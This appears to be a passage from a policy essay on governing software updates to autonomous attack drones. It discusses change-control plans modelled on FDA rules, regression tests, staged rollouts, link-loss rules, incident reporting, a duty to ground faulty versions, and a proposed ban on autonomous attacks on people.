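Under the Pentagon's directive, officials could take longer to decide whether a retrained recogniser "substantially differs" from the approved one than the vendor took to retrain it. They could avoid most of these disputes by approving a whole family of drones within *approved operating limits*, meaning the targets, places, times and software behaviour that testers have checked. The approval would list the changes that the vendor may make without asking again.

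The closest American proposal is the Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. An approval under the bill would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". A system updated every two weeks would change 78 times in that period, and because the bill doesn't define "substantially similar", people could still dispute whether an updated system needs a new approval. The bill would also put one official in charge, the under secretary for research and engineering, whereas the directive requires three officials to agree.

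The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter scheme for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers to describe in advance which changes they plan, how they will develop and test them, and what effects the changes could have. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the drone that hunts T-72 tanks might look like this:

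| Change | Rule |
|---|---|
| Retrain the recogniser on new pictures of T-72s | Allowed if it finds at least 90% of tanks and mistakes no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles on the testers' secret pictures |
| Use a new radio frequency | Allowed after a test of the link and the abort command |
| Add another type of tank | New approval |
| Change what the drone does when it loses its link | New approval |
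| Remove the modem | New approval |

The numbers in the first row do the most to limit which changes the plan allows. European law also lets the makers of medical AI define changes in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how much detail they must give. A drone plan that allowed "improvements to target recognition" without giving numbers would permit almost any change.

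In at least one encouraging case from medicine, the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it under a plan of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, and that the makers checked subgroups of patients to confirm that it did no worse than the previous version. A drone's testers could likewise check that an update does no worse with buses, ambulances and tractors.

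Recall records are harder to interpret. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 162 recalls among 878 AI medical devices. They list software design as the cause of 68, or 42 per cent, and software changes as the cause of only seven. But manufacturers were still investigating the causes of another 37. Most AI devices also do not change once they are on the market, as Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS*, so there were probably few updates to go wrong.

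A plan can cover only the changes its writers foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes this objection about medical AI, and the objection is stronger in war, where armies update drones largely because the enemy has done something unexpected. Still, the type of change is often predictable even when the details aren't. For example, planners can expect drones to need new frequencies even if they don't know which ones the enemy will jam. Officials could keep a fast review for surprises, such as a new kind of decoy.

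Incremental certification is unproven for weapons. *Software-Defined Defence* (2026), by Sofia, Mendez and colleagues at the German institute fortiss, lists its use for defence software as something to demonstrate between 2027 and 2029.

### Automatic tests on every release

How well a change plan works depends on the tests that enforce it. In its testing manual, the Pentagon already tells testers to automate regression tests where they can, and both Senate bills would legally require checks that later changes haven't degraded critical safety features.

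Afdideh and colleagues say the FDA's guidance doesn't specify which results should trigger an update or a rollback, so they built a system with explicit rules. It tests each retrained program and approves it, approves it with conditions, refers it to human reviewers or rejects it. In a trial with software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, one retrained version had a recall of 70.2 per cent. That was above the fixed minimum of 66 per cent, but it was 2.1 percentage points below the first version and the rules allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so the system referred it to reviewers.

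The comparison with the first version is worth copying, because it would catch the slow decline that the Pentagon's directive could miss. The trial is modest evidence, though, because the researchers deliberately created most of the faults. It showed that the rules worked as written, but not that they would catch a fault nobody had thought of.

The same system monitors the version already in use and raises an alarm when new data stop resembling the old. With batches of 500 patients, it detected every switch to a different hospital and gave no false alarms, but it was less reliable with small batches. A similar alarm could warn a drone force that its drones were photographing roads unlike any in the tests, even if nobody knew what the drones had hit. But it might need data from hundreds of flights, because a thousand pictures from one flight mostly show the same weather.

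### A few drones first

Automatic checkers have faults too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bug in its checker had let the faulty file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already reached customers worldwide, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand. The company then promised to release such updates in stages.

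A drone force could do the same by loading a release onto 20 drones, then 200, then the rest, while keeping the old version ready to reinstall (*rollback*). This would limit the damage from a fault that testing had missed. But the first 20 drones would still carry warheads, so a safer first stage would put the new recogniser on unarmed reconnaissance drones, which usually come back. Engineers could then compare what it would have attacked with what was there.

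Soldiers facing a new jammer won't want to wait for a staged rollout of an update. They may not have to if the update only changes the radio frequency, because a drone with a bad radio usually just fails. This assumes that losing the radio doesn't make the drone start searching for targets on its own.

Someone must also have the authority to return the software to an earlier version. The June memorandum bars vendors from changing or disabling military AI without approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This sensibly prevents a vendor from disarming a unit during a battle. But a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault would have to find an official before correcting it, even outside working hours. The Pentagon could give advance approval only for returning to the last tested version, and require the vendor to warn the unit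 first.

### Testers and lawyers who can refuse

Congress has told the Pentagon to fund its independent testing office properly, but the Pentagon has asked for less money. Giving the office a fixed share of each programme's budget would make its funding harder to cut. Three per cent of the Drone Dominance Program's budget would be $33 million, about twice the price of the drones for one set of 2,995 trials.

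The Coons-Reed bill would make the testing office responsible for autonomous weapons regardless of how the Pentagon bought them, so cheap drones would no longer escape its oversight. But operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft would be exempt from both testing and review, so an interceptor escorting attack drones could undergo neither.

The Patriot missile system is the best evidence for using independent testers. They found a misclassification problem that the Army never fully fixed, which suggests they also need more power. They would need the authority to block a software release unless a named senior official overruled them in writing. Hegseth objects that testing delays weapons, but this objection is weaker for routine releases that a computer can check overnight.

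Some legal scholars want lawyers to follow software throughout its life as well. The HALO Act comes close, with continuous monitoring to identify changes that need more testing or another legal review. The Coons-Reed bill, by contrast, would let the under secretary waive an updated legal review for longer than a year during a conflict, which is when updates come fastest.

There is no published evidence on how well continuous legal review works. Few legal offices could examine 26 releases a year for every drone, but if they helped write the change plan, they could set limits in it and examine only the releases that exceed one. For example, the plan could bar the drones from searching towns if they misidentify more than one bus in 1,000.

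### Limits on each attack

The ICRC, the UN experts' December draft and the HALO Act all call for limits on what an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long. The UN draft would also limit the number of attacks. These limits are meant to prevent a drone from straying outside its intended area or searching long after its commander's information is out of date.

A timer is probably the most dependable safeguard because a drone's clock needs no outside signal. An enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation, which may cause a drone to miscalculate its position. A ten-minute timer also keeps a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour within about 10 kilometres of where its search began.

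The number of attacks is harder to limit, since drones without radios can't track how many others have already struck. A commander could limit it by launching 50 drones, finding out what they hit and then deciding whether to launch more. But attacking in waves gives the enemy time to recover and is less likely to overwhelm its defences.

Limits on area and time do not protect a bus that is inside the permitted area at the permitted time. They reduce the number of buses at risk, so they help a great deal in open country and much less in a town. The HALO Act would partly account for this by requiring senior review for base-defence weapons whose engagement zone includes densely populated areas, but it would leave the exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed craft unchanged.

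### When the link fails

The simplest rule is for a drone to abort when it loses its link, because the operator can no longer stop it. But this rule encourages jamming, since a good enough jammer would then be a complete defence against the fleet.

Suppose jamming cuts off 70 of every 100 drones from their pilots, half of them before the pilot has marked a target, and every drone that finishes its attack hits. Under a strict rule that drones must abort when they lose contact, 30 of the 100 hit, so ten hits take about 33 drones. If drones may finish attacks on targets already marked, 65 hit, and ten hits take about 15 drones. If the enemy improves its jammers and cuts off all 100, the strict rule yields no hits and the looser one yields about 50.

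The HALO Act adopts the looser rule, under which a drone that lost its link could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. This would forbid the T-72 search mode and permit the homing that the Shrike and many drones in Ukraine already use. The rule is a good compromise because it preserves most of the military value and lets a person choose the target.

This safeguard doesn't protect a bus that pulls up beside the tank in the last minute before the strike. A recogniser might help if the drone used it only to break off attacks. Its mistakes would then usually spare a tank, whereas mistakes by a recogniser used to choose targets can kill bus passengers.

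Senator Kelly's bill would require fail-safes that enable manual control when a weapon is jammed or spoofed. An operator cannot steer a drone over a jammed link, so the drone would need a second link, such as a fibre-optic cable. The bill requires these fail-safes only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a $2,000 drone could be allowed to go without them.

Aborting an attack also carries risks, because a drone that flies home with a live warhead endangers its own side, and one that crashes may leave an unexploded warhead where a child could find it.

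### Group orders, friendly markings and mixed software

Hepworth and colleagues propose that commanders direct robots by stating their intent, and OFFSET's commanders coped best when they gave orders to groups of robots. The danger is that the software may carry out an order in a way the officer did not intend, as with the instruction to bring the Patriot launchers to ready.

A clear group order would specify the targets, area, time limit and maximum number of attacks, and what each drone does if it loses its link. The screen should show how many drones have accepted that order and how many are in some other state, much as pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers. An officer who thought 300 drones were waiting for consent would see that 50 of them were free to attack. Nobody has published a test of such a display with armed drones. The display also can't help if a bus joins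 a column of targeted vehicles after the order is given, so the time limit should be short.

Friendly markings are meant to prevent friendly fire. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification friend or foe (IFF) systems after Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft, but an encrypted military transponder can cost far more than a small drone. Cheaper options include a coded infrared light, a short radio reply or a painted pattern like those Russia's V2U drones may use to recognise one another.

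Cheap markings have a mixed record. In March 2003 two American A-10 pilots saw the orange panels that marked British armoured vehicles in Iraq, took them for rockets and attacked, killing a soldier. Software might do better if engineers trained it to recognise the panels. An enemy could copy a fixed pattern, so the pattern would have to change often. Above all, a mark should only be a reason to hold fire, and crews should not treat a missing mark as a sign of danger, which was the mistake with identification friend or foe (IFF) systems.

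Using different software in different drones limits how many of them a common-cause failure can affect. Some airliners have flight computers with separately written programs for this reason. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its main and backup guidance units, which ran the same software, failed within a tenth of a second of each other.

Mixing software makes the worst failures less severe, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the average number of mistakes. If 2,000 drones are split evenly among four recognisers, a bad release affects 500 drones instead of all 2,000, but any of four vendors might issue one. An enemy who learns to fool one recogniser may not fool them all, though the Knight and Leveson experiment is a reason to expect some shared faults. Four programs also need four sets of tests, and that extra work is easier to justify for recognisers than for battery displays.

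### Records, reports and a duty to stop

A one-way drone has to transmit its recording before impact, but one compressed picture would often be enough to tell a tank from a bus. If jamming blocks the transmission, a second drone could watch from a distance. Ukrainian crews often use a second drone this way to record hits.

The HALO Act would have the testing office run a central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour. Liang reported that the Senate committee's version would also include near misses. The advocacy group ARI welcomed the idea in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, where its president, Brad Carson, called reporting part of the "foundational infrastructure" for using these systems safely.

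Good evidence from aviation supports sharing reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly done the same thing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. NASA has run a national reporting system since 1976. It removes names from reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

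A soldier who might have killed civilians has more to fear than a pilot who flew too low, so a military version would need similar protection for honest mistakes without shielding crimes. The HALO Act provides for a repository but includes no such protection. Secrecy is another obstacle, though vendors could receive a description of a fault without learning where the strike took place.

Experience with medical AI suggests that a repository of drone incidents could also miss gradual declines in performance. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports about AI devices, which found that the FDA's database can't capture a slow loss of accuracy because that isn't an "adverse event". A drone repository should therefore also count uneventful flights, so that analysts can calculate an incident rate.

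The last safeguard is a duty to stop flying drones with the faulty software version after a serious error. The Coons-Reed bill would require a way to switch off weapons that behave in unintended or illegal ways, but that requirement wouldn't oblige anybody to use it. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down, American regulators sent pilots instructions and let the other aircraft keep flying. A second crashed less than five months later, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

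Commanders could object that grounding a fleet in wartime also gets people killed, and that an enemy might stage an incident, such as a burning bus, to trigger a grounding. These are good reasons to ground only the drones with the suspect version and restore the previous one, but weaker reasons to let the unit that wants to keep flying make that decision.

### A faulty update reaches 2,000 drones

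Suppose the Army has 2,000 of the T-72 drones, with an approved search mode that mistakes one bus in 1,000 for a tank. Each drone passes about ten buses before it finds a tank. The vendor then issues an update that raises the error rate to one bus in 200. If all 2,000 drones flew with the update, they would attack nearly 100 buses instead of about 20.

The change plan allows retraining only if the error rate stays at or below one in 1,000. The automatic test runs overnight on 10,000 secret pictures of civilian vehicles and finds about 50 mistakes, when the limit allows ten. The release stops before any drone has flown with it.

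If somebody skipped that test, independent testers could still fly 20 drones with dummy warheads in each of 14 conditions, for 280 flights in total. Those drones would pass 2,800 buses and mistake about 14 for targets, so the testers would almost certainly notice. If the independent tests were skipped too, the first 20 armed drones would probably hit one bus. That would be weak evidence of a fault, because the old version also had an 18 per cent chance of hitting at least one. After another 200 flights, the total would be about 11 buses, compared with two for the old version, which would make the fault hard to miss.

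Suppose the new recogniser makes the extra mistakes only when low sun shines on wet roads, one of 50 equally common conditions. The secret pictures include no such scene, so the release passes the test. To have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault, the collection would need to show about 600 buses in that light.

| Safeguard | Fault in all conditions | Fault only on wet roads | Armed drones flown by then |
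|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test on secret pictures | Caught | Missed | 0 |
| Independent flights in 14 conditions | Caught | 18% chance | 0 |
| First 20 drones, on one day | Suspicious at most | At most 2% chance | 20 |
| Next 200 drones, over five days | Caught | At most 10% chance | 220 |
| First mission of 300 drones on wet roads, with review of the last pictures | Already caught | Caught | 520 |

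On that mission the drones make ten attacks a minute, and one attack in 20 hits a bus. If reviewers see pictures of every attack, the first bus appears after about two minutes on average. If the order to stop then takes five minutes, as it nearly did on the *Gettysburg*, about 70 drones will have attacked, hitting three or four buses. Without the order, all 300 drones would attack and hit about 15. If the commander had launched 50 at a time and checked the results, he or she would probably have found the fault after two or three buses had been hit and the drones had made 270 armed flights in all.

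The duty to stop then protects everyone near the targets of the other 1,480 drones, which would hit about 74 more buses if they flew in the same light. If a technician needs five minutes to roll back each drone by reloading it over a cable, ten technicians need about 12 hours, and the drones have to stay on the ground until they finish.

Every safeguard after the test flights depends on somebody learning what the drones hit. If the drones send no pictures and nobody watches them, either fault could go unnoticed until all 2,000 had flown. In the legal review, the lawyers wouldn't catch the fault on wet roads either, since they would have seen the same clean test results as everyone else. Limits on time and area would reduce the number of buses the drones passed. Using different software across the fleet would leave perhaps 500 drones with the fault instead of 2,000.

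### Safeguards that work against each other

Lost links cause the most serious conflict, but not the only one. Recorders and friendly signals both need the drone to transmit. Transmitting can reveal the drone's position, and jamming may prevent it, so records are least likely to be available for the flights that most need them.

Releasing software updates in stages slows the spread of faults, but it also delays fixes. A correction that stops drones from attacking ambulances should reach the whole fleet quickly, yet rushing it can introduce new faults. Commanders can avoid this dilemma by returning to the previous version if it still works. If the enemy has since learned to jam that version, commanders must choose between it and one with an unknown fault.

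A command that stops every drone at once is also a tempting target for hackers, because an enemy who stole the code could ground the fleet during an attack. Giving each group of drones its own code would limit that risk, but the operator would need longer to stop them all. For drones over a town, a slower stop command still seems much better than none.

### A ban on autonomous attacks on people

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and many campaigners and governments agree. Under such a ban, a drone could search for tanks or radars by itself, but a human would have to select any person it attacked. People inside a tank could still be killed, because the ban depends on what the weapon searches for.

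There is a practical case for drawing the line between equipment and people. A working T-72 tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, whereas soldiers become protected when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone, and its pilot held back and led him into captivity. Software in the pilot's place would have to recognise such pleas, which might look different every time.

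Civilians also outnumber soldiers in most inhabited places. Suppose a recogniser identifies 95 per cent of armed soldiers and mistakes one civilian in 100 for a soldier. In a village with 50 soldiers and 2,000 civilians, it would pick out about 47 soldiers and 20 civilians, so about 30 per cent of its targets would be civilians. Many supporters also argue that it is degrading for a machine to decide that someone should die. This moral argument won't persuade people who think the outcome matters more than the method, but the numerical argument doesn't depend on it.

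Rivals might not comply with new restrictions. Russia opposes them, and an enemy could reprogram a drone that targets tanks to target people, using a software update that inspectors would never see. The record of past treaties is mixed. The United States, Russia and China all joined the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which was adopted before any army relied on them. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they fear an invasion by Russia, which never joined it.

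Small armed drones already look more like mines than like blinding lasers, since both sides in Ukraine depend on them to kill infantry, so a treaty would probably not restrain Russia soon. Whether a country should adopt the rule for itself is a separate question. Under the rule, a pilot could still mark a soldier and let the drone finish the attack despite jamming. The army would lose only the ability to send drones to look for people unsupervised. Ukraine has had a stronger motive than almost any other country to allow such searches but still formally forbids them, although officials have discussed loosening the ban.

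The nearest American proposal is weaker. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), three members of the House introduced a bill in July that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of these weapons, with an exemption for missile defence. Because any one of the three would suffice, one supervisor with a veto over hundreds of drones might meet the requirement.

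Another clause in the same bill could achieve more by requiring commanders, for the first five years, to verify AI-generated targets using a source that isn't AI. Read strictly, the clause would rule out any attack based only on the recogniser's output, whether the target was a person or a tank.
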